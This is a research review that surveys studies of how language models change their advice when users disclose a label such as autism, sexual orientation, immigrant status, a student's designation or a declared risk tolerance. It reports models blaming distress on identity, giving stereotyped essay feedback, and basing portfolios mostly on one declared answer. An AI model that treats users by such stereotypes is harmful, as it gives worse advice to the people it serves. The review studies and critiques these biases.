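The dating row is closer to what one would expect if the label were a clue to the trait. Naming autism moved the advice about 60% of the way from the advice for the opposite trait to the advice for the trait, which would be consistent with the models estimating a 60% chance that an autistic user is uninterested in romance. But the traits in this condition included "ugly" and "loner" as well as "asexual", so it is hard to say which belief about autistic people the result would reflect.

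In the last row, disclosing autism made the models less likely to recommend confrontation, but so did calling oneself "dangerous" or "calm". The shift may reflect caution towards anyone who discloses something personal. The row does not support the idea that models treat autistic users as dangerous. In DeepSeek and Llama, the label and the trait even had opposite effects: both models recommended confrontation less often to autistic users than to users who disclosed nothing, but more often to "dangerous" users than to "calm" ones.

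### What the audit cannot separate

The audit compares one kind of label with another, because "introverted" and "shy" are labels too. Its trait conditions therefore do not test whether models use descriptions.

The audit also never combines the autism label with a described trait or feeling, so no user is both autistic and extroverted, or autistic and excited about going out. None of the other studies in this section combines a label with contrasting accounts of behaviour either.

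The audit did not include a matched paraphrase, so it can't show how much any rewording would change the advice. This matters most for the smaller effects. Disclosing autism raised the rate of advice to decline invitations by 28 to 59 percentage points in all six models, and ordinary rewording is very unlikely to shift every model that far in the same direction. Even with a paraphrase control, the audit would need a comparison with something like "I have asthma" to show whether the effect is specific to autism or follows the disclosure of any diagnosis.

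Finally, the models had to pick one option. In ordinary use, the reply might be a suggestion to go for half an hour, or a question about what the user finds tiring. Wohn and colleagues acknowledge that the forced choice is artificial, and some of their interviewees made the same complaint.

### Affirming or infantilising?

Whether the extra caution is a mistake depends partly on what autistic users want. Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65. They showed the participants how the advice changed after disclosure, along with longer replies without the forced choice.

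The participants disagreed about the cautious advice. One "really appreciated" it and did not want a model to push them into burnout. Another said, "It's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Advice against asking someone out made one participant furious, while another thought it "kind of makes sense" in that situation. Some found the caution helpful in one example and patronising in another.

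One participant objected that a model "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". Even if the statistic is accurate, advice that suits most autistic people can still be wrong for the rest.

Despite these complaints, most participants said they would disclose their autism when asking for advice about other people. Several preferred to describe relevant traits or needs instead of writing "I am autistic". Another suggestion was to ask the same question with and without the disclosure and compare the answers. The study had eleven participants, so it can show that opinions differ but not how common each opinion is. The researchers had also chosen the examples to illustrate their main results.

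### A longer profile

Some users put a whole profile in the system prompt instead of a single word. Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, tested such profiles on two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each profile gave a diagnosis (ADHD, autism, dyslexia, or both autism and ADHD) along with personality traits and preferences about tone, detail and format.

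The models answered 24 questions with no profile, with a profile, and with a profile plus instructions on how to adapt. Some questions invited the models to recommend *masking*, which means hiding one's traits to seem "normal". Two language models rated how strongly each reply encouraged masking, from 0 to 4.

| Model | No profile | Profile | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
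| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The profile alone changed the style considerably. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from about two per reply to fewer than 0.5. But the profile hardly changed how much the replies encouraged masking. The instructions did reduce this encouragement, unsurprisingly, since one of them was not to recommend masking.

This result need not contradict the autism audit, in which a single word changed the recommendation, because the two studies measured different outcomes. A model can tell an autistic user to skip a party without telling them to act normal, and the average masking score also includes questions on unrelated subjects, such as technical explanations. Each profile combines a label with traits and preferences, so we can't tell from the study which of these changed the style.

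### When a label becomes the explanation

A label can also change how a model explains the user's problem without changing most of the practical advice. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.3 in March 2026 with 50 real questions from a counselling website. They asked each question as written, then with an added sentence saying the writer was straight, and then with one saying the writer was, for example, gay, bisexual or transgender.

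The practical guidance remained broadly similar, but ChatGPT mentioned the writer's identity for 39 of the 50 questions in the LGBTQIA+ version and only 2 in the straight version. The coders judged that it put unnecessary emphasis on identity in 9 cases in the LGBTQIA+ version and none in the straight version. When a man asking how to cope with depression caused by chronic pain added that he was gay, ChatGPT's advice included "Don't isolate, especially as a gay man."

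In one case, the practical help changed. A mother asked how to help her daughter with severe depression and obsessive thinking. When the question said the mother was a lesbian, all three replies focused on supporting her emotionally and offered practical strategies only if she asked again.

These counts probably overstate how often a user would see such replies, because Callihoo and colleagues asked each question three times per version and counted a behaviour if it appeared once. They also used the ChatGPT app with its default settings, which may have let information pass between chats. In one reply to a question that mentioned no sexual orientation, ChatGPT treated the writer as bisexual. That detail may have come from an earlier conversation, or the model may have made it up.

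In *CompAIssionate Other* (November 2026), Goel, Nguyen and colleagues ran a larger test of the same problem. They took more than 1,300 social media posts by people in distress, most of whom expressed suicidal thoughts or described self-harm, and removed any that already mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality or similar characteristics. They then added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" to the beginning of each post and left the rest unchanged. They collected replies from six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.5 9B and GPT-4o mini.

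Each post had 16 versions. Nine named a marginalised identity, four named a majority one (straight, cisgender, White or Christian), and one had no added sentence. The other two said "student" or "teacher". These two controls help show whether any personal disclosure would have the same effect, a question the autism audit left open.

Models recognised the risk of suicide and recommended crisis services at nearly the same rates for marginalised and majority identities, but their explanations of the distress differed. GPT-5 nano judged whether each reply presented the writer's identity as a cause of the distress when the post did not. A researcher checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 49.

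| Model and posts | Marginalised identity | Majority identity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Reddit | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, self-harm collection | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, Reddit | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, self-harm collection | 8.9% | 0.2% |

The other four models did this less often, and one almost never did. Rates also varied widely between labels, which the averages don't show. Gemini blamed the distress on the writer being an immigrant in 34% of replies to the self-harm collection, but no model did the equivalent in more than 1.6% of replies to Muslim writers or 1.4% of replies to students and teachers. The effect therefore depends on what the label means, not just on whether the writer disclosed something.

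In some replies, the label replaced a fact that the writer had given. One writer was recovering from surgery and worried about rent. When the post included "I'm White", the reply mentioned "financial worries". When the post identified the writer as an immigrant, the corresponding sentence of the same model's reply mentioned "your immigration status". In another pair, shame about "your emotions" became shame about "your bisexuality". A single pair proves little because a model can word two replies differently by chance, but the difference in rates over hundreds of posts shows that such replacements are not all due to chance.

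Discrimination harms people's mental health, so some of these guesses may have been right. Goel and colleagues measured whether the post supported the explanation, not whether the explanation was true. Still, the people posting had usually said what was troubling them, and the model's reply could have included a question about whether immigration status was part of the problem.

The models also did not reliably use the label to give useful help. Between 15% and 28% of replies to LGBTQ+ writers recommended a service for their group, such as the Trevor Project. Fewer than 3% of replies to immigrants, whose distress the models most often blamed on their identity, recommended a service for immigrants.

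Goel and colleagues then gave the models detailed instructions developed with a clinician. Averaged over the six models, the share of replies that blamed a marginalised identity fell from 1.9% to 0.3% for the Reddit posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% for the self-harm collection. The models also mentioned identity less often overall, so the instructions may have suppressed some relevant support as well as unfounded guesses.

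### The same essay with a different student

Writing feedback allows a cleaner comparison between a label and evidence about a person, because the model is given the student's work. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B to act as an English teacher and comment on each of 600 persuasive essays by eighth-grade students.

The study kept the essays the same and changed only a sentence in the prompt, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student has a learning disability designation." The labels covered race, gender, achievement, motivation, disability and whether the student was an English language learner. The label comes from whoever sets up the feedback tool, not from the student who receives the advice.

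The changes in the comments followed stereotypes. For English language learners, the comments focused more on spelling, verb tenses and vocabulary, and less on evidence and counterarguments. For students with a learning disability, they more often recommended shorter and simpler sentences. Comments for Hispanic students also focused more on English, although the prompt did not include their first language. One comment for a Black student suggested discussing how community service could empower "young Black leaders".

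The tone changed too. Students labelled high-achieving were told they might "consider" expanding a "compelling" argument, while those labelled low-achieving were told they "should" correct an error. Tan and colleagues call these patterns *marked pedagogies*, approaches to teaching that change with the label.

To measure the shifts, the researchers found the 20 words most characteristic of the feedback for each label. To find these words for race, gender, achievement and motivation labels, they compared the feedback with feedback for a contrasting label, such as White or male. For disability and English learning, they compared it with feedback that had no label. They then calculated what percentage of the words in each piece of feedback were on that list, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic.

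| Label | Without any label | Change with the label (points) | Change with the contrasting label (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low achievement | 10.6% | +2.4 | −4.3 (high achievement) |
| English language learner | 4.9% | +3.8 | none tested |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | +3.3 | none tested |
| Black | 1.0% | +1.9 | +0.4 (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | +2.0 | +0.3 (White) |
| Asian | 2.4% | +1.4 | +0.3 (White) |
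| Female | 6.1% | +0.6 | −0.4 (male) |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | +4.3 | +1.0 (motivated) |

The label "Black" increased the words typical of feedback for Black students by 180%, the largest proportional effect of any label, but mainly because those words were rare to begin with. In absolute terms, the largest increase was for "unmotivated", at about four extra words in every hundred. The label "White" also slightly increased the words typical of feedback for Black students, so about a fifth of the effect of "Black" may come from mentioning race at all.

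These figures are probably too high. Tan and colleagues chose the words because they were more common in the labelled feedback, then measured how much more common they were in that same feedback, so some increase was inevitable. Choosing the words using half of the essays and measuring them in the other half would give a better estimate.

The study's essays came from two assignments, and the researchers also made separate word lists for each, which allows a rough check of this kind. For achievement, disability, English learning and motivation, 63% to 72% of the words appeared on both lists. For race and gender, only 24% to 38% did, although many of the remaining words were close synonyms. The results for the first four are therefore more secure.

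The dataset includes the students' real characteristics and a score for each essay. The labels in the prompt often had about ten times as much effect on the measured words as these real differences did. This is the result closest to the question of labels and descriptions, but the comparison favours the labels because the researchers chose the words for their sensitivity to labels. Using the words that best distinguish strong essays from weak ones might give a different ratio.

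Even so, much of the shift is hard to justify. An essay contains the same spelling mistakes whoever wrote it, so the label is little help in deciding which ones to correct, though it could reasonably affect how a teacher explains them. The models were also prompted for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", so they had reason to use whatever they knew about the student. But more comments on grammar meant fewer on reasoning, and a student with a weak argument needs to hear about it with or without the label.

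When Tan and colleagues gave the models only a name, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily, the effects were smaller and less consistent than when they gave explicit labels. Feedback tools that receive such labels from school records may therefore stereotype students more than tools that receive only names.

### When the category comes from the description

The studies so far put a label into the prompt and examine the output. In *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (October 2026), Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan instead gave GPT-4o a sentence describing an ADHD symptom and made it choose between "women", "men" and the irrelevant word "basketball". In other trials, a woman's name and a man's name replaced the first two options. Because gender was the model's answer and not a cue in the prompt, the study does not show whether men and women with the same symptoms get different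 advice.

Its results also depended heavily on the format. Excluding irrelevant and invalid answers, GPT-4o matched sentences about inattention with women 80% of the time when it chose between the words "women" and "men", but only 39% of the time when it chose between names. The order of the options might explain part of this reversal, because "women" always came before "men", while the man's name always came before the woman's. Order can't explain everything, though, because GPT-4o chose the woman's name 61% of the time for sentences that combined inattention with hyperactivity, even though her name came second.

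Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan mention an earlier study that comes closer to the missing test. In 2025, Schnepper and colleagues changed the gender of patients in descriptions of eating disorders and kept the clinical details the same. But the models filled in psychological assessments and did not advise the patients.

A model can also infer a category from a description that never names it. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, accounts of people's symptoms without a diagnosis and asked questions such as whether they would want the person to marry into the family. In one example, a model inferred major depression from the symptoms and accepted the person because the condition was treatable. The task was a survey rather than advice, but it suggests a limit to the interviewees' idea of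 describing their traits instead of disclosing autism. If a model infers autism from the description, its reply may still reflect the stereotype.

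## Does financial advice use the whole client profile?

Investors also give an adviser a label and a description. The label is their declared risk tolerance, such as "conservative" or "aggressive". The description covers their age, income, savings and debts, what they are saving for, and how soon they will need the money. If two investors both call themselves aggressive, the one saving for retirement in 30 years can wait for stocks to recover after a crash, but the one who needs a house deposit in two years can't.

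Investment advice is a useful test because regulators already require advisers to consider more than a client's declared risk tolerance. Under *suitability* rules, an adviser must consider how much risk a client can afford as well as how much they are willing to take. Declared risk tolerance is evidence of willingness, while age, income, time horizon and *liquidity* (how easily the client can get cash) bear on what the client can afford.

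### Measuring how much one fact counts

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether language models take the whole client profile into account. They use the term *heuristic collapse* for a decision that should rest on many factors but rests on one or two. Their study appeared in April 2026 and covered GPT-4o (from 2024) and three sizes of GPT-5.4.

Ross and Lo invented 1,000 clients aged 25 to 75, with incomes from $15,000 to $920,000 and savings of up to $8.2 million. The profiles also varied in debt, dependents, education, marital status, investment experience, time horizon and risk tolerance. Real people's savings tend to rise with age, so it is hard to tell whether an adviser is using age or savings. They therefore used *Latin hypercube sampling*, which spreads each characteristic evenly over its range and keeps the characteristics nearly unrelated. The correlations between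 age, income and savings were all below 0.07.

Each language model received a client's profile and a menu of 20 investment products, divided the client's money among the products and explained its choices. Ross and Lo then grouped the products into seven asset classes. For each class, they fitted a *surrogate*, a simpler statistical model that predicts the language model's allocation from the client's characteristics. The surrogate was either a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, or a ridge regression, which adds up weighted characteristics.

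A surrogate shows how important each characteristic is to its predictions. Ross and Lo turned these importances into shares that add up to 1, then squared and summed them to get the *feature concentration*:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Suppose risk tolerance has a share of 80%, and age, income, horizon and savings have 5% each. FC is 0.80² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65. If each of the five has a share of 20%, FC is 5 × 0.20² = 0.20, the lowest possible value for five characteristics. The highest is 1, when one characteristic has a share of 100%.

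FC means little if the surrogate predicts badly, so Ross and Lo also report R², the share of variation in the allocations that the surrogate reproduces. They treat a high R² and a high FC together as the sign of heuristic collapse.

### What the GPT models used

GPT-4o's stock allocations had an R² of 0.88 and an FC of 0.78. Almost all of that concentration came from risk tolerance. The table shows risk tolerance's share of importance in each model's stock and bond allocations, with and without web search.

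| Model | Stocks, no search | Stocks, search | Bonds, no search | Bonds, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

Ross and Lo report the share as 57 to 88% across most models, but that range fits only GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano. The two larger GPT-5.4 models spread their weight more widely. For cash and savings, GPT-5.4 gave the most weight to the client's liquid assets (30%). Most of the models gave little weight to income, and age and time horizon had much less weight than risk tolerance.

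Web search helped unevenly. In GPT-4o, it lowered FC by 65% for cash and by 45% for tax-advantaged accounts. Ross and Lo report that it raised FC by 16% for stocks, but the top share fell from 88.2% to 80.8%, which implies a decrease of 12 to 16%, so the plus sign is probably a mistake. In GPT-5.4 Mini, web search increased the weight of risk tolerance for both stocks and bonds. It also made different clients' portfolios more alike in all three GPT-5.4 models.

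Without search, GPT-4o's portfolios overlapped least between clients, but its stock allocations depended most on a single client characteristic. Someone comparing a few of its portfolios might have concluded that it tailored its advice well.

The written explanations could have given the same impression. The prompt asked the models to explain how the client's profile had led to the allocations. GPT-4o often linked its choices to particular client characteristics, and GPT-5.4 discussed debt, liquidity and tax when it searched the web. Two other language models compared explanations written with and without web search on qualities such as depth and relevance to the client. Ross and Lo did not test whether the facts an explanation mentioned had affected the portfolio.

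### When one fact deserves most of the weight

A high FC can result from good advice. In all four models, the main influence on tax-advantaged accounts was whether the client was saving for someone's education. In GPT-4o, this fact had a share of 84%, and FC was 0.70. The menu included a 529 plan, a US account designed for education savings, so the goal should largely decide whether a client gets one.

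Risk tolerance also has a strong claim to a large share of the weight in decisions about stocks. In the simplest textbook model of investment, the best share of stocks is

stock share = expected extra return on stocks ÷ (risk aversion × variance of stock returns)

In the formula, doubling a client's risk aversion halves the stock share, and age and income have no effect. More realistic models include future wages, which are one reason to hold more stocks when young. Ross and Lo accept that good advisers will disagree about the right portfolio, but they claim that the right rule should not be close to one with a single input.

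FC can also make a rule look closer to that than it is. For example, an invented adviser might recommend 15 percentage points more in stocks for each step up a four-level scale of risk tolerance, and half a point less for each year of age. The recommendation then rises 45 points from the lowest risk level to the highest and falls 25 points from age 25 to 75, so most people would say this adviser takes age seriously. But if clients are spread evenly over the ages and risk levels in Ross and Lo's study, risk tolerance accounts for 82% of the variation in the recommendations and age for 18%, which gives an FC of 0.70.

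The gap looks so large because variation depends on the square of an effect, and FC then squares the shares of variation. The result also depends on which clients are in the sample. If the clients included only the two middle levels of risk tolerance, the same rule would attribute 47% of the variation to risk tolerance and 53% to age. The result depends on the type of surrogate too, because importance in a ridge regression is based on the size of the effects rather than their squares.

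A single figure for importance can also hide a rule that applies to few clients. An adviser might follow risk tolerance for most clients but recommend no stocks to anyone with large debts and no savings. If only 2% of clients are in that position, debt will seem unimportant on average, even though it changes the advice for the clients who can least afford a loss.

Comparisons between the models are more reliable than the absolute figures. All four models received the same profiles and menu, so the sample can't explain why risk tolerance had a share of 88% in GPT-4o's stock allocations and 55% in GPT-5.4's.

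GPT-4o's low weight on age is also unlikely to mean that it hadn't learned to connect age with risk. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026), GPT-4o answered a broker's risk questionnaire while playing different investors. Its average risk score was 29.9 as an investor in their twenties and 19.9 as one in their fifties. Answering as an investor is a different task from advising one, but the result suggests that the model had learned the connection. In the advice task, it had a declared risk tolerance to rely on instead.

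### Other models and other facts

Ross and Lo tested only one company's models. Agliata and Hasso (2026), in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026. Each model advised 1,000 invented clients five times each, choosing a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks every time.

The table shows how much worse a statistical model predicts the recommendations if it leaves out one characteristic. Larger numbers mean the characteristic matters more.

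| Characteristic | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 7,144 | 6,831 | 4,987 |
| Time horizon | 5,493 | 4,594 | 4,533 |
| Goal | 186 | 172 | 186 |
| Income | 154 | 128 | 88 |
| Age | 80 | 43 | 287 |

Risk tolerance again mattered most, but time horizon mattered almost as much in all three models, so they don't appear to be relying on a single input. The difference from the GPT-4o results could come from the newer models, the simpler choice of portfolios or the range of horizons (5 to 30 years).

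Characteristics with smaller numbers could still have a substantial effect. The odds that GPT 5.5 would recommend a riskier portfolio were ten times as high for an income of $300,000 as for one of $50,000. The models also responded differently to some facts. GPT 5.5 and Gemini recommended safer portfolios for education savings than for retirement, whereas Claude recommended riskier ones.

In parts of the data, clients with the risk tolerance label "conservative" always got the portfolio with 30% in stocks, even if they had a longer investment horizon or a higher income.

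Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, found that GPT-5.2 recommended that older people hold a smaller share in stocks, as standard theory suggests. The model also gave men and women different recommendations. Two thirds of that gap arose because men and women wrote different prompts, and the other third came from gender labels attached to otherwise identical prompts.

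The working paper *One Advisor for the Whole World?* posed the same portfolio problem to language models in the languages of 21 countries. It reports that the models gave nearly the same advice across countries, although their explanations referred to local conditions. The models also failed to account for the household's assets and debts, even when the prompt stated them.

### Comparison with human advisers

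Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, reached a more favourable conclusion than Ross and Lo. They collected recommendations from 32 models for 64 investor profiles and judged the advice generally suitable. Larger models responded more to the investor's characteristics than smaller ones did. On past data, the recommended portfolios would have performed about as well as professionally managed benchmark portfolios.

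That comparison doesn't show how a human adviser would have treated the same clients. The profiles varied in risk preference, home country, sustainability preference, gender and investment experience, but not in age, income or time horizon. A model could therefore have done well without being able to weigh those last three against a client's stated risk tolerance.

Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, compared language models with human advisers more directly. In late 2019 and early 2020, 190 private-bank advisers in Western Europe read descriptions of ten fictional clients and recommended one of seven portfolios to each, from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest). ChatGPT and Gemini later received the same descriptions. The advisers' average recommendation was 3.68. When the prompt contained no information about a human adviser, ChatGPT's average was 0.19 lower and Gemini's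 was 1.15 lower. The models' recommendations also covered a narrower range than the advisers', so the models distinguished less between clients.

Human advisers are an imperfect standard, though. Those who held more stocks themselves were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (2024) reports an experiment in which professional and lay advisers both responded to investors' characteristics broadly as portfolio theory recommends, but their own characteristics and portfolios also affected their advice.

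The most relevant comparison for labels is a 2026 study by Rumpf and colleagues, described in *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026). It found that one language model's advice responded about three times as strongly to declared risk tolerance as advice from professionals and lay people did. Because the response is so strong, it matters how consistently clients declare their risk tolerance.

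### The same client, asked twice

People often change their answer when asked about their risk tolerance again. The US Survey of Consumer Finances interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009, and asked them to choose one of four statements about how much financial risk they were willing to take, from none to substantial. Among households in which the same person replied both times, 41% chose a different statement in 2009. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.47.

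Bakshi and colleagues used these answers to audit seven models in October 2026. They gave each model two versions of the profile for each of 800 households. Both versions contained the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets from 2007, but one had the 2007 risk answer and the other had the 2009 answer. The model then recommended what percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks. The table gives the average change in the recommendation, in percentage points.

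| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The last column shows that random variation in the replies can't explain this label effect. Rewording the prompt in three ways changed no model's average swing by more than 2.5 points.

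The financial crisis of 2008 fell between the two interviews, so some people may really have become more cautious. Bakshi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 171 people in Basel and Berlin. These people had rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. More than a third changed their rating by at least two points. The change in rating alone moved the advice by 11 to 18 percentage points on average.

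Another test came close to crossing labels with descriptions by having the models advise 100 households from the 2022 survey at every rating from 0 to 10. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks, whatever the client's age or wealth. At a rating of 10, the seven models recommended an average of 85% in stocks to clients under 40 and 55% to those aged 60 or over. The models thus used age mainly when the rating allowed for stocks.

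This may be reasonable for someone who refuses all risk. But it also means that changing an answer shifts a young client's advice more than an older client's. In the main audit, the average swing was 20.4 points for households under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 or over. The younger households also changed their answers more often.

### How much should an unsteady answer count?

The earlier calculations about introverts took the label as given and asked how strongly it predicts what someone wants. A declared risk tolerance raises a further problem, because the same person may choose a different label next time. The usual remedy in the theory of measurement is to move the answer part of the way towards what the other facts predict:

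estimate = prediction from facts + λ × (answer − prediction from facts)

The weight λ depends on the answer's reliability ρ, for which Bakshi and colleagues used the correlation between the two answers, and on R², here the share of the variation in answers that the facts predict:

λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

The four statements are numbered here from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk). If a client's age, income and wealth predict an answer of 2 but the client answers 3, the best estimate of their attitude is 2.33. A change of one level in the answer should therefore change the estimate by only a third of a level.

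To test whether the models already made such an allowance, Bakshi and colleagues added a note saying that answers to the question were very reliable. Without the note, the answer had 96 to 100% as much effect as with it in five models, 89% in Claude Haiku 5.5 and 77% in Claude Sonnet 5.5. The formula would give 33%. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have.

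These ratios are less certain than the swings. The excess would look too large if a model ignored the note and discounted the answer in both cases. Real changes in attitude between 2007 and 2009 would also inflate it, because they make the answer seem less reliable than it is. If the true reliability were 0.8, higher than Bakshi and colleagues have seen for any single question of this kind, six models would still move their advice 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as the formula implies, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 would move its advice by about the right amount.

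Telling the models that the answer was unreliable reduced the swings, but the models then advised clients who had said they would take no financial risk to hold an average of 22% in stocks, instead of 4%. This could usefully correct the advice for a client who had picked the wrong statement, but it overrode the preference of anyone who meant what they said. The warning also halved the models' response to changes that clients really intended.

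Asking the client about the change worked much better. In a scripted test, 200 households gave an answer one level away from their previous one. When the models advised at once, the recommended stock share moved by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser first asked about the change and the client replied that the new answer was a mistake, the share moved by only 1.9 points. When the client replied that the change was deliberate, the share moved slightly further than it had without the question. However, the researchers supplied both the question and the unambiguous replies. A real client may be unsure which answer is right, and a model may not ask.

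## Does evidence about a person outweigh a short statement about them?

A client can declare their risk tolerance in a few seconds. A model with access to old conversations or account records may have evidence of what the client has done over months or years, and this evidence can contradict the declaration. People give such evidence a lot of weight when they judge a stranger, at least in their stated judgments, but it is less clear that language models do.

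Most studies that compare the two kinds of information ask a model to predict what someone will do or prefer, rather than to advise them. The results are still relevant to advice because an adviser needs some idea of what the user wants. But a statement can deserve more weight in advice than in prediction, so a model that predicts poorly because it believes statements too readily will not necessarily give poor advice. If someone who has avoided the gym for a year writes "I'm going to start exercising", a forecaster should doubt it, but an adviser should still help them start.

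### Promises in a game

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, tested how eight open-weight models weigh what people say against what they have done, using recordings of a game between students and chatbots. Each of 42 students at a Chinese university had played six rounds against each of five chatbots, for 1,260 rounds in total. In every round, the student and the chatbot could talk before each chose to cooperate or defect. Each got 2 points if both cooperated and none if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 points and the other got none. A student could therefore gain by promising to cooperate and then defecting.

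An announced choice names an action rather than a category, so it is not a label. But a model can follow it as it would a label, without weighing it against the record of the person's earlier choices.

Afterwards, the eight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, predicted each student's choice. They had to answer with a single letter, with reasoning disabled. The main analysis left out each student's first game. In the remaining 1,008 rounds, students announced a choice 646 times. The table shows how accurate the predictions were when the models saw only the earlier choices in the same game, and when they also saw what the student and the chatbot had just said.

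| Rounds with an announcement | Number | Choices only | Choices and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student kept their word | 470 | 76% | 95% |
| Student broke their word | 176 | 65% | 17% |
| All | 646 | 73% | 74% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the models got about 90 more predictions right in the first group and about 85 fewer right in the second. These figures imply that the share of predictions matching the student's announcement rose from 65% to 92%. Always predicting what the student announced would have been right 73% of the time, and the models with the dialogue did hardly better.

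Any forecaster who gives announcements some weight, even the right weight, will do better when people keep their word and worse when they don't, so the table does not show that the models trusted the students too much. Better evidence comes from the 53 rounds in which a student's announcement conflicted with their record, because they announced a choice they had not yet made in that game. Given only the earlier choices, the models gave an average probability of 13% that the student would do as they said. Adding the dialogue raised this to 69%. The students kept their word in 40% of these rounds.

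The models' estimates were too low without the dialogue and too high with it. The dialogue multiplied the estimated odds by about 15, but a factor of 4.5 would have been enough to move the estimate from 13% to 40%. The 53 rounds came from only 20 students, so the true rate could plausibly be between 25% and 58%, but even 58% is well below the models' estimate with the dialogue.

Zhang and colleagues also made a counterfactual edit. They took rounds in which the student had announced nothing and added one sentence, such as "I will choose to cooperate this round." Before the edit, 75% of the predictions matched what the student had really done. This rose to 98% when the added sentence agreed with the student's real choice and fell to 8% when it didn't. On average, the added promise to cooperate moved the models' log-odds 1.34 times as much as reversing the student's previous choice did. In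 the students' real behaviour, an announcement of cooperation had only about a third as much weight as the previous choice. (The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from edits and the second from a correlation.)

People make a similar mistake. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Chen and Houser in which participants overestimated how often others would keep their promises.

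### Putting words and deeds side by side

Students who had already broken their word in a game later cooperated in only 29% of rounds, but the models predicted 60%. Their prediction was still 49% when they had both the students' choices and the dialogue from earlier rounds, which contained the broken promises. The models had to connect the promises to the choices themselves.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the earlier dialogue with a plain list of what the student had said and then done in each round. The models' prediction for students who had broken their word fell to 40%. For announcements that conflicted with the student's earlier choices, their estimate fell from 69% to 40%, which matched the actual rate.

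So the models could use the evidence, but used it much better once someone had made the comparison. With reasoning enabled, they might have made it themselves. The error may also differ in size when models give advice, because these students had a motive to mislead, unlike most people who ask for advice. Someone who tells a budgeting assistant that they will spend less next month is more likely to be optimistic than dishonest. But the remedy would still be to list what they planned to spend each month beside what they spent.

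Information helped less when the models had to infer more from it. Students cooperated more with chatbots whose main personality trait they shared, but the models' predictions barely reflected this. Adding the students' personality test scores to the prompt removed only about a quarter of the resulting error.

### A profile or a conversation

A demographic profile is a short summary too. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (September 2026) compared such profiles with conversations. They had seven models answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and values, as each of 1,000 respondents would.

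The models received one of three kinds of information:

- **No profile:** nothing about the person.
- **Profile:** the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.
- **Dialogue:** a conversation of up to five turns in which the user asks for career or investment advice and mentions the same kind of facts in passing, as in "I'm 57, working a clerical job in Serbia".

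Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own. They also measured the *homogenization rate*, which is the share of people for whom

distance(model's answers, group's typical answers) < distance(person's answers, group's typical answers)

The typical answers are the median answers of people who share a characteristic, such as an age group. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all the questions. Zhong and colleagues calculated the rate for six characteristics and averaged the results. Replacing the model's answers with those of another random member of the group gives a rate of about 50%, which they treat as the human baseline.

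The dialogue columns below average the career and investment conversations.

| Model | Accuracy, no profile | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, dialogue | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
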